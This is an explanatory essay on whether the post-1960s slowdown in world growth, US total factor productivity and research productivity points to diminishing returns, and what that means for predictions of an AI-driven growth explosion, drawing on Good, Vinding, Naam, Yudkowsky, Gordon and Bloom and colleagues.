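# Whether slowing technological progress signals diminishing returns, and what that implies for a sharp acceleration of growth

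## The argument that humans already improve themselves through technology

Humans gain new abilities mainly by building tools and institutions, not by changing their bodies or brains, and they build most new tools with the help of older ones. This process has made the world economy many times larger over the last two centuries, but its annual growth rate has fallen since the 1960s. Some writers, including Magnus Vinding and the software engineer Ramez Naam, infer that the process now has diminishing returns, with each unit of effort bringing less improvement than the last. They see artificial intelligence as one more tool in the series and think it unlikely to cause a growth explosion, a rise in the growth rate far beyond historical levels.

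One common threshold for a growth explosion is world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, which would double the economy in under three years. At 3 percent, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes about 23 years. Some scenarios go much further. An economy that doubled every two months would grow by 6,300 percent a year.

### Good's hypothesis

The expectation of an explosion goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur".

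Later writers mostly quote a fuller version from Good (1966). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could "design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the paper to 1965 and treats it as the origin of the concept of the technological singularity.

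Good's case is special because the product and the designer are the same thing. A machine that designs machines passes each gain on to the next round of design, whereas a better loom does not make a better loom designer. Still, "unquestionably" is stronger than the premises justify. They imply a series of better and better machines but not its pace, which could speed up or slow down depending on how much harder each improvement is than the last.

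The hypothesis is still widely used. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls a version of it almost the default story of AI progress. In this story, once AI systems do all of AI research, each generation builds a better successor, and superintelligence in every domain soon follows. Reed doubts that the last step would happen.

### Civilisation as a self-improving system

Critics such as Naam and Vinding accept that such a loop exists but argue that it began long ago. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding points out that people have always built their most advanced tools with the most advanced tools they already had. Computer programs now do calculations that no human could do, and engineers in nearly every field depend on them. Superhuman abilities thus already help to build superhuman abilities, and growth has so far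 continued without an abrupt explosion.

Vinding takes his main example from a 2010 article by Naam. Naam argued that greater-than-human intelligences already exist, in the form of people working together with software and large stores of recorded knowledge, and he used the chip maker Intel as an example. Intel uses large teams of people and computers to develop each generation of microprocessors. The faster chips then improve Intel's ability to develop the next generation, because more powerful computers run more sophisticated simulations and the design software takes over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each chip.

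Yet Intel did not experience runaway growth. Naam observed that Google's revenue, staff and servers had all grown more slowly over time in percentage terms, and that the same was true of Intel and most technology companies of a reasonable size. He explained this by pointing out that positive feedback in nature and in markets is accompanied by negative feedback, which tends to slow growth. Vinding adds that even a company of this size is a tiny part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it.

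The Intel case shows that a system can improve the means of its own improvement without speeding up, which counts against arguments that infer an explosion merely from the existence of a feedback loop. The case is weaker evidence about how fast such a loop can go, because Naam's figures measure the size of companies. A company's revenue can level off because its customers have bought enough or its competitors have caught up, even while its ability to design chips keeps rising. Vinding acknowledges that computing power itself grew exponentially for many decades by many measures. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so this was neither an explosion nor the slowdown that Naam found in the companies.

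A company may also be the wrong comparison. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online wiki Arbital, says that a company runs on human minds and cannot redesign them. It can hire more thinkers but not faster ones, and it cannot copy its best engineer. Had a company the size of Microsoft tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have entered its strongest player, but the rest of its staff would have added little and the world champion would have won. Boeing, however, designs airliners far better than any single Boeing engineer could, because many people can share the work. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence through speed, through collective work and through quality of thought, and finds that corporations come close only to the collective kind. So Intel's loop improved its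 chips and software but left the people in it much as they were.

### Two meanings of intelligence, two models of growth

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "intelligence". Many AI researchers define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In ordinary use it has a narrower meaning, an individual's cognitive ability, which is closer to what IQ tests measure. Vinding, in a critique of an essay by Lukas Gloor, complains that people who expect an intelligence explosion shift from the narrow meaning to the broad one. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and no more energy would be available. People might improve their machines more quickly, but they would have to start from the machines they had, and many of those are within a few doublings of the highest efficiency that physics allows.

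Vinding makes a similar point about chimpanzees in a passage from the book that Sotala quotes in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*. He argues that thirty humans without the knowledge and tools of earlier generations would rule the Earth about as little as thirty chimpanzees do. In his view, the species differ because humans can accumulate information, especially through language, and millions of them cooperate in doing so.

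Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, make nearly the same distinction. They use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. They also argue that techne varies more between individuals than intelligence does, so if machines overtook human techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive. The reasoning seems to be that machines would take a long time to cross such a wide range. A machine that can do more than a farmer with hand tools may still be far less capable than an engineer with a laboratory. But the transition would be prolonged only if machines moved through the range slowly, and a machine that could operate the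 laboratory's equipment as soon as it understood it might cross much of the range at once.

Vinding builds two models of growth on this distinction. In the first, individual human cognition is by far the main driver of economic and technological progress. It is also the main bottleneck, an input that holds back the whole because the others cannot replace it. The key measure in this model is how many human cognitive abilities machines have surpassed. They had surpassed none in 1500, a few in 1950, such as calculating the decimals of pi, and many by 2020. Once the number is large enough, human cognition stops holding progress back, and the economy might double within months or weeks. Vinding places Good, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky near this model.

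In the second model, human cognition is one bottleneck among many. Scientific instruments, mines, factories and energy supply also limit what people can build next. Vinding argues that if engines or telecommunication had vanished in 1950, growth would have turned negative until people had reinvented and redeployed them. Humans may still be the most important single part of this network, but their share of the work shrinks as machines do more. AI systems that surpassed 80, 90 or even 100 percent of human cognitive abilities would leave the other bottlenecks in place, so technological progress would roughly follow existing trends. Vinding finds this model considerably more plausible, and says Naam and the AI researcher François Chollet hold similar views.

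The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler do not fit either model well. Both expect many AI systems spread across an economy, as in the second model, but still think explosive growth quite likely. Someone can therefore reject the idea of a single machine improving itself in isolation without ruling out an explosion.

Vinding's historical evidence for the second model also leaves some room for doubt. Growth would have stopped without engines, but it would also have stopped without people or food. This shows that engines were necessary, but whether they were a bottleneck depends on what more of them would have done. Vinding also observes that human brains are no larger or more advanced than they were 20,000 years ago, while tools and culture have changed drastically, and he credits the latter with the growth. But a period in which brains stayed the same can't show what better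 brains would have done. The number of brains also increased over that period. Far more people lived in 1500 than in 20,000 BC, and more still in 1950, and growth was faster each time.

### The argument step by step

Neither Naam nor Vinding sets the case out as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. Humans and their tools already form a self-improving system.
2. The growth rate of this system has fallen while machines took over ever more cognitive work.
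3. Diminishing returns best explain the fall.
4. AI would continue the same process.

Therefore a sharp acceleration of growth is unlikely.

Few people would deny premise 1 if "self-improving" means only that today's tools help to make tomorrow's. The argument depends more on premise 2. Vinding reasons that if human cognition were the overriding bottleneck, growth rates should rise as machines relieve it in one domain after another. But growth in the world economy fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, even as computers spread. The economics writer Noah Smith makes a similar point about current AI on his blog Noahpinion. He thinks that artificial general intelligence, whatever one calls it, is certainly here by now, and that the world is still much the same. That may be so, but little time has passed, and the world would look the same if the effects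 were merely late.

Premise 3 is an inference to the best explanation, but there are other possible explanations, including slower population growth. If one of these accounts for most of the fall, the fall is much weaker evidence about the returns to better technology.

Vinding calls each of his observations weak evidence against a future growth explosion, but thinks that together they give considerable reason for scepticism. How much they give together depends on how independent they are, and Vinding grants that several are closely related. For instance, innovations per person may have declined simply because people had already made the most significant ones, in which case these two observations should not be counted as separate evidence.

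### Growth rate and absolute growth

A falling growth rate does not mean that progress is ending. An economy with an output of 100 that grows by 5 percent in a year adds 5. If it grows by only 3 percent once its output has reached 800, it adds 24, nearly five times as much. The world economy has followed roughly this path since 1960.

In the same example, returns have diminished relative to existing output. For every 100 units of it, the economy used to add 5 a year and now adds 3. The total added each year shows no diminishing returns. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from people having different quantities in mind.

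Vinding expects the economy to keep growing in absolute terms. He calculates that if it grew at about 3 percent a year for another 200 years, it would then add more than eleven times today's entire output in a single year. He thinks a continued gradual decline in the growth rate is more likely, but his position is compatible with a great deal of further progress, including in AI. He doubts that the growth rate will rise so sharply that the economy doubles in a year or less.

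The distinction also helps with an exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky. Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, said in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that civilisation's loop of self-improvement had produced only "measurably linear progress". Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He said that a graph of world output refutes the claim on almost any timescale.

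He is right about output. Linear progress means adding the same amount every year, so an economy that always added 5 would grow by 5 percent at a size of 100 and by about 0.6 percent at 800. World output has grown much faster than that, although its percentage growth rate has not held steady since 1960. Chollet's case is stronger for science, where he saw no more progress in physics from 1950 to 2000 than in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history, but he blames human bureaucracies and would not expect a single unified machine to have that problem.

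### Whether AI would continue the same process

The most direct objection is to premise 4. Earlier tools left the human brain as it was, and no one could multiply researchers at will, since every new scientist starts from scratch and takes decades to educate. With AI, it would be possible to redesign the part of the system that does the thinking, and anyone with enough hardware could run more copies of it. If so, past progress through tools lacked the two features most likely to speed it up.

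In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky responds at length to Chollet's argument that the self-improvement loop was already running and that better brains would not change it qualitatively, any more than earlier aids to intelligence had. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "precedented, therefore harmless". He argues that if "self-improving" covers every positive feedback loop, it also covers the neutrons in a nuclear weapon, where the loop's speed makes it destructive.

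Chollet had also written that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky suggests that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, with access to computers but without new experiments in physics or biology, progress might become 50 times faster. By contrast, he thinks that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up research by a factor of 5 at most. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how other bottlenecks can absorb most of a gain (95 percent of the extra speed in the first case) and still leave a very large one, which is easy to overlook when choosing between two models.

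His other evidence comes from games. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that human minds do not combine very efficiently and that Naam's collective intelligences may be less formidable than their size implies. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself. Vinding responds to this kind of example by arguing that AlphaZero, its successor, needed decades of work by many people on hardware and algorithms before its few hours or days of practice. The program also learned by trial and error with readily accessible feedback, which few parts of the economy provide.

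Vinding also argues that machines would depend on human society for a long time because most of what people do at work is not written down anywhere. Workers on an oil rig know which knobs to turn and how, and others can learn this only through repeated trial and error. Sotala, who found Vinding's case the most compelling of its kind, replied in 2017 that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which machines were becoming good at. Computers already outperformed people at recognising faces, which is close to one of Vinding's examples. The AI company DeepMind had improved power usage efficiency in Google's data centres by 15 percent, although engineers had already optimised them heavily. Sotala expected businesses to install more sensors and rebuild their operations around AI, so that much of the old know-how would be obsolete by the time a fully general AI arrived. He conceded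 that the systems of the time needed about 10 million labelled examples to match people at a task. His examples also came from places where data was plentiful, so they leave open whether machines could learn the skills of oil rig workers.

Sotala then describes an explosion that doesn't require a single self-improving machine. AI systems might at first do best by trading with people, as Vinding expects. But a mind that thought a thousand times as fast as a human would experience an hour of human work as a wait of about six weeks, so it would rather hire another machine. Over time the machines would trade mostly with one another. Sotala takes the idea from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who imagined an AI population growing from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. This scenario is consistent with Naam's picture of intelligence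 as distributed across a network, but not with his conclusion.

The argument's weakness, as Sotala himself notes, is that the speed advantage applies only to purely mental tasks. For anything physical, the machines might as well order what they need from people. A reader of his post commented that slow manufacturing and transport would rule out an explosion within minutes or days, and that it might take several decades if progress depended heavily on physical experiments. Vinding makes much the same reply to the objection as a whole. Even if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, hardware and energy production would soon limit their progress, and they would again have to advance the entire economy.

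He also asks why the next cognitive abilities that machines acquire should matter more than the earlier ones. Computers have been vastly superhuman at calculation since about 1950, and growth did not explode. One possible answer is that strategic planning or writing code matters more to growth than arithmetic does. Another is that AI may overtake existing tools that are improving more slowly. Suppose the existing tools for some kind of work improve by 5 percent a year, while AI is worse at that work but improves by 20 percent a year. The trend in the economy reflects the older tools until AI passes them. After that it reflects AI's faster rate, which the earlier trend would not have predicted. This answer requires a large gap in growth rates, and *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI cognitive labour is growing hundreds of times faster than human cognitive labour.

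Vinding replies that machines overtake people task by task, not all at once, and that businesses adopt them roughly as they improve, so the effect on growth should be gradual too. That is a fair description of the past seventy years, but it may not hold once machines also do the last of the research tasks. Until then, the remaining human researchers, who are few and slow to train, partly limit the pace of research.

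## How far growth and productivity have slowed

"Growth has slowed" can refer to world output, output per person, output per hour of work, or total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. All four grew faster in the mid-twentieth century than they do now, but they slowed at different times and by different amounts. Output per hour has recently picked up in the United States.

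### World output

According to the World Bank data Vinding uses, the world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and about 3 percent a year in the 2010s. His figure for the 2010s includes 2010, when economies were recovering from the financial crisis, and excludes 2020, when the pandemic shrank them. Both choices raise the average for the 2010s, so they can't have caused the decline.

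Newer World Bank data are consistent with this, showing growth of around 3 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The same data show that growth averaged about 4 percent in the 1970s and has been close to 3 percent in most decades since. Vinding calls the decline steady and fits a straight line to it, though he admits that the line fits badly. A better description is a drop in the 1970s and early 1980s, followed by forty years without a clear trend.

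Personal computers, the internet and smartphones all spread after the drop, and growth did not return to its old rate. Machines therefore took over a great deal of cognitive work without setting off an acceleration, which supports Vinding's argument. But if each further advance in computing had brought a smaller gain, one might expect growth to have kept falling as these technologies spread. It didn't, which counts against his argument.

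About a third of the fall in total growth comes from slower population growth. World population grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and by a little over 1 percent in the 2010s. Growth in output per person also slowed, from more than 3 percent a year in the 1960s to just under 2 percent in the 2010s. It was even lower in the 1980s and 1990s, at not much over 1 percent a year. The later recovery owed a lot to China and India, which were adopting technology that richer countries already had. World averages mix this catching up with progress at the technological frontier, but a claim about diminishing returns to invention is mainly about the frontier.

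Most economists expect the decline to continue. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites a review of long-range projections, which concluded that growth in output per person would most likely keep falling in most countries, and a report by the accounting firm PwC with similar projections. Such forecasts rely heavily on the recent trend, so they provide little independent evidence about whether it will continue.

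### The argument from doublings

Vinding also uses the economist Brad DeLong's 1998 estimates of world output since one million BC. Robin Hanson relied mostly on these estimates when he argued that growth tends to jump to ever faster modes. Hanson expected a new mode within about seventy years, in which, as Vinding reports, the economy would double every seven to sixteen days. Vinding thinks the same estimates are now evidence against this prediction.

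Vinding compares the world economy's underlying growth rate at a given date with the rate three doublings later, when the economy is eight times as large. Up to 1960, the later rate was always higher. For example, the economy doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, growing by less than 0.1 percent a year on average, and the Industrial Revolution then brought much faster growth. From 1950 to 1970, growth averaged above 5.5 percent a year. The economy has doubled about three more times since 1960, but the rate has fallen. Vinding puts it at 2.65 percent for 2021, using the average for 2015 to 2022. The average for 2020 to 2022 alone is 2.01 percent, which he considers too low because of the pandemic recession.

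Nobody recorded world output in 600 BC, and estimates for most of history multiply a guess at population by a guess at income per person. By the estimates Vinding uses, output per person was only about 50 percent higher in 1500 than in 20,000 BC, so the early growth rates are mostly population growth rates. If the true population at some ancient date was half of what historians think, the count of doublings in output is off by one.

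Vinding grants that the estimates are far from perfectly reliable, but argues that three doublings used to take so long that civilisation had clearly become better at growing by the end of them. This argument is convincing for comparisons across the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose more than tenfold, but less so within antiquity, where both of the growth rates being compared are small fractions of a percent and depend on guesses about population.

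The long intervals can also hide slowdowns. Between 600 BC and 1715, growth could have stalled for centuries or turned negative during a plague without affecting a comparison of two dates so far apart. The latest three doublings took only about sixty years. Slowdowns as short as the present one could have happened many times before without showing up in this test, so the test would make the present one look unprecedented even if it were not.

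The result also depends on comparing growth rates at two dates rather than the time the doublings took. On DeLong's estimates, the three doublings before 1960 took roughly seventy years, and the three since then took slightly less, about sixty. Growth did slow within those sixty years, since the first two doublings took 37 years together and the third, from 1997 to 2021, took 24. If the economy keeps growing at 3 percent, the next three doublings will take about seventy years, and both methods will then show the reversal.

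It would still be only one reversal. The period since 600 BC contains just four separate runs of three doublings, and the growth rate fell during one of them. One case is enough to refute the idea that growth always speeds up as the economy gets larger, but not to tell a permanent peak from a pause. The starting point was also unusually high, because Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the war. Vinding himself claims only weak inductive evidence that growth is generally declining.

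### How TFP is calculated

An economy can grow without better technology if more people work or if workers have more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is an attempt to measure growth without these two sources. Statisticians measure output, labour and capital, and TFP growth is what remains of output growth after they subtract the growth of the inputs. Economists call it a residual because nobody measures it directly.

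For the United States, the official source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The Bureau divides an index of output, adjusted for inflation, by an index of combined inputs. For small changes this is nearly the same as a subtraction:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are the portions of total cost that go to capital and labour. In 2025, the output of private businesses outside farming rose by 2.6 percent, capital input by 2.7 percent and labour input by 1.1 percent. The Bureau's figure of 1.7 percent for the two inputs combined implies shares of about three eighths for capital and five eighths for labour, since 0.375 × 2.7 + 0.625 × 1.1 = 1.7. Subtracting 1.7 from 2.6 leaves 0.9 percent. The Bureau gives 0.8 because it works with unrounded numbers.

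Hours worked rose by only 0.4 percent in 2025. Most of the rest of the increase in labour input came from changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. The Bureau weights hours by wages, so an hour of better-paid work counts for more.

TFP is only a rough measure of technology, because it includes everything that raises output without raising measured inputs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources as sources of TFP growth. If workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, TFP rises even though nobody has invented anything. Errors in measuring output or inputs also affect TFP.

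Some technological progress is not counted in TFP. The Bureau treats research and software as capital, so when firms spend more on software, part of the resulting growth counts as a contribution from capital, and TFP includes only the rest. In 2024, capital input grew by 2.7%, and this kind of intellectual property accounted for 1.6 percentage points of that growth.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are more skilled or because total factor productivity (TFP) has risen. A warehouse that buys more robots of an old type will probably ship more parcels per hour of human work, but its TFP rises only if it gets more output from each unit of its combined inputs. In 2025, US labour productivity grew by 2.2 percent. Extra capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in the make-up of the workforce 0.4 and TFP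 0.8, which do not sum exactly to 2.2 because of rounding.

### The United States since 1920

The economist Robert Gordon gives the best-known long series on US productivity growth in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6 percent from 1970 to 1994, 1.0 percent from 1994 to 2004 and 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014. TFP doubles in about 37 years at 1.9 percent growth and in more than 170 years at 0.4 percent.

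In Gordon's figures, the growth rate at the technological frontier fell by almost four fifths, while the growth rate of world output fell by about two fifths. His figures are therefore better evidence for Vinding's case than the world data Vinding relies on most. They also include a decade in which growth partly recovered, so the slowdown hasn't been a smooth approach to a ceiling.

John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built a TFP series that adjusts for how hard firms use their workers and machines. In a recession, a factory may run at half its capacity while all its machines still count as capital, so unadjusted TFP falls even though technology has not worsened. Fernald's adjusted series has much the same shape as Gordon's. Growth was roughly 2 percent a year until 1973, about half a percent until the mid-1990s, well above 1 percent until about 2004,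 and then slow again.

In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014), Fernald found that the last of these slowdowns began before the recession of 2007 to 2009, so the recession can't have caused it. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that produce information technology or use it intensively. He concluded that the fast decade was exceptional and that growth had since returned to normal.

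If Fernald is right, computers raised the growth rate for only about ten years, and the increase was small compared with a growth explosion. Vinding can accept this, because he agrees that information technology has been a key driver of recent growth and denies only that it has made growth explode.

The Bureau's figures extend the record to 2025. They cover private businesses outside farming and use different periods from Gordon's, so they are not an exact continuation of his series.

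| Average growth per year | TFP | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Both measures have grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, a fairly large improvement that would cut the time output per hour takes to double from 47 years to 32. But this only returns growth to its average since 1947, which is also 2.2 percent according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

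Strong growth in the third quarter of 2026 did not change the average rate of US labour productivity growth since late 2019, which remained at 2.2 percent, the same as at the end of 2025 (Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* (Mutikani, 2026) reported that output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent from July to September, when economists had expected 2.8. An annualised rate is what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a full year, which it seldom does. Over the twelve months, output per hour rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

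Early estimates are also revised a good deal. The Bureau raised its estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent and cut its estimate for the first quarter from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, as Quartz (2026) reported. Even the average since 2019 was 2.0 percent until March 2026, when the Bureau raised it after finding that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. Its estimate of output did not change. This revision accounts for more than a quarter of the difference in growth between the current period and the one before.

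Analysts nevertheless see some improvement. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* advises caution about single quarters but finds generally firm increases since late 2022. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) says growth strengthened after an unstable start to 2025.

The case is weaker for TFP. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, gives growth of 3.9 percent in 2021, −1.1 in 2022, 1.6 in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 0.8 in 2025. The first two numbers reflect the reopening after the pandemic and its aftermath, and the average depends heavily on which of them one includes. Growth averaged 0.7 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, almost as low as in 2007–2019, but 1.3 percent from 2023 to 2025, as high as in the best period in the table.

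The 2025 figure is preliminary, and a typical revision could change it noticeably. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised the estimate of private business TFP growth in 2024 by 0.2 points to 1.5 percent, and by March 2026 the estimate was 1.6 percent. The Bureau notes that people often view productivity as a long-run measure because changes in production take time to implement, and six years with a pandemic in the middle are too short a period for that.

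The improvement is also uneven, and manufacturing has largely missed it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in August that manufacturing labour productivity has risen by only 0.5 percent a year since late 2019, compared with an average of 2.1 percent since 1987. TFP fell in 65 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2022 and in 70 in 2023. In the wider economy, TFP rose in 13 of 21 major industries in 2024. The Bureau names retail and the group that includes farming, forestry and fishing as the leaders, and neither is an obvious place to look for the first effects of AI.

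AI may still have contributed. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, suggests that investment in software may be starting to raise output per hour. That investment grew by 11.1 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset. Because software counts as capital, it could raise labour productivity without raising TFP, whose growth fell by almost half in 2025. But capital's contribution also shrank that year, from 1.1 to 0.9 percentage points, so neither TFP nor capital, the two places one would look for AI's effect, added more to growth than the year before. Labour productivity growth fell from 3.0 to 2.2 percent in 2025 and was about the same over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

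### Europe

Europe has done worse than the United States. According to *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, labour productivity in the European Union rose from 22 percent of the US level in 1945 to 95 percent in 1995 and has since fallen below 80 percent. That fall means output per hour grew about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than in the United States for nearly three decades.

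Until 1995 European firms could grow quickly by copying American methods, so some slowdown was to be expected as they caught up. But they then fell behind again. A worldwide shortage of new ideas can't explain that, because American firms were using better methods that Europeans could have copied. At least part of Europe's slowdown must have other causes, which is a reason not to treat every fall in productivity growth as evidence about the limits of technology.

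### Output that the statistics miss

A common objection is that the slowdown is partly an illusion. Search engines, online maps and video calls are often free, but official statistics value most output at its price. If people switched from paid goods to free ones, measured growth would fall even though they were better off.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson tested whether the slowdown appears only because output statistics miss the value of free digital goods. US labour productivity growth had fallen from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–2015. Without that fall, Syverson calculated, the economy would have produced about 3 trillion dollars more in 2015, or more than 9,000 dollars per person. The missing value of free digital goods would have to be about that large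 to account for the whole slowdown.

Existing estimates of what the internet is worth to its users, beyond what they pay for it, fall far short of that sum. Syverson also looked at the industries that make digital technology and provide services with it. To account for even a modest share of the missing output, these industries would have to have grown several times as fast as the statistics show.

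Another of his tests uses the fact that a country's total income should equal its total output. If firms pay workers to make free products, the wages count toward measured income but the products do not count toward measured output. Measured income did exceed measured output after 2004, but the gap had opened before productivity slowed, and it came from unusually high profits, not from wages.

Syverson's most convincing test compares countries. Productivity growth slowed in dozens of them, but no more in those that produced or used a lot of digital technology than in the others. This result does not depend on estimates of the value of free services such as internet search.

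*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, 2016) corrects the official prices of computers and other equipment, which understate how quickly the products improve. The correction raises growth both in 1995–2004 and afterwards, but raises it more in 1995–2004, when American factories made more of the equipment. It therefore makes the slowdown in labour productivity larger, while changing the slowdown in TFP less. If, hypothetically, official statistics understated annual growth by 0.5 percentage points before 2004 and 0.3 points afterwards, the true slowdown would be 0.2 points larger than the official one.

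Byrne and colleagues accept that free services have made people better off, but they classify most of the gain as a better use of people's own time. Someone who fixes a tap at home after watching a repair video online has saved money and effort, but no plumbing firm has become more productive. The Bureau's measure of business output excludes household production. Byrne and colleagues also estimate that these gains are too small to make up for what people lost through slower growth in the market economy.

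Both studies cover the slowdown after 2004. The larger fall in Gordon's figures came around 1970, long before free digital services existed, so a failure to count those services can't explain it.

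## Whether new ideas have become harder to find

Growth can slow because people do less research or because their research achieves less. In the United States, research effort has risen enormously since the 1930s while TFP growth has fallen, so less research can't explain the slowdown there. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) concluded that each researcher now contributes far less to growth, both in the economy as a whole and in almost every product examined. The paper is the main empirical support for premise 3 of the argument, that diminishing returns best explain the slowdown.

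### How Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity

They treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × number of effective researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers raise the yield of a crop by 2 percent a year, and a generation later it takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

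Bloom and colleagues count effective researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average wage of highly educated workers. If that wage is $100,000 a year, a laboratory with a budget of $20 million counts as 200 effective researchers, even if it employs only 120 people and spends the rest on equipment. Dividing by output per person instead of the wage changes the estimated decline in research productivity across the whole economy from 5.1 percent a year, the main estimate, to 4.4 percent.

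For the whole economy, research productivity is the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the number of effective researchers. In the United States, that number rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, yet TFP grew more slowly at the end of the period than at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 14 years.

This total could be misleading. Suppose an economy goes from ten products to a hundred, with a hundred researchers working on each product throughout. If every product still improves by 2 percent a year, the economy has ten times as many researchers but grows no faster, even though research on each product is as productive as before. Some growth theories explain the national figures this way. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual products, where an increase in the number of products can't produce the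 result.

### Moore's law and the other cases

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is growth of 41 percent a year, or 35 percent with continuous compounding, the figure they use. The pace stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, while the number of effective researchers at chip makers and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

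If the industry had 100 effective researchers in 1971, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took them two years, or 200 researcher-years. By 2014 there would have been 1,800 researchers, and a doubling would have taken 3,600 researcher-years. The number of transistors doubled between 21 and 22 times over the period, so each doubling took on average about 14 percent more work than the one before.

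An increase of 14 percent per doubling is small compared with the whole economy, where Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell more than eightfold each time TFP doubled. Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the economy only because chips improved so quickly. Moore's law is the most quoted example of ideas getting harder to find, but it is the case in which each improvement raised the difficulty of the next one the least.

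| What improved | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | −5.1% |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% |
| Wheat yields, crop protection included | 1969–2009 | −3.3% |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% |
| Cotton yields, crop protection included | 1969–2009 | +1.3% |
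| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Sales of publicly traded firms | three decades | −11.1% |

Estimates of research productivity for crops depend heavily on which research is counted. Seed companies greatly expanded their breeding and genetic research after 1969, so counting only seed research produces a steep fall in productivity. Research on pesticides and other crop protection grew more slowly, and including it makes the fall gentler for wheat and turns it into a rise for cotton. On this broader count, cotton is an exception to the claim in the article's abstract that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

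For drugs, Bloom and colleagues divide the yearly number of newly approved substances by the number of effective researchers. By 2007 this ratio had fallen to about an eleventh of its 1970 level, but approvals then picked up, and by 2014 the ratio was back to about a fifth. They also estimate the years of life saved per published clinical trial on cancer. For every 100,000 people, this figure rose in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than eight years in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

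The firm data are the noisiest. Bloom and colleagues compared the R&D spending of publicly traded firms with their growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per employee. Research productivity fell on every measure, by 4 to 15 percent a year. But company figures, including Naam's for Intel and Google, are weaker evidence about ideas than figures for chips or drugs.

### Why research might achieve less

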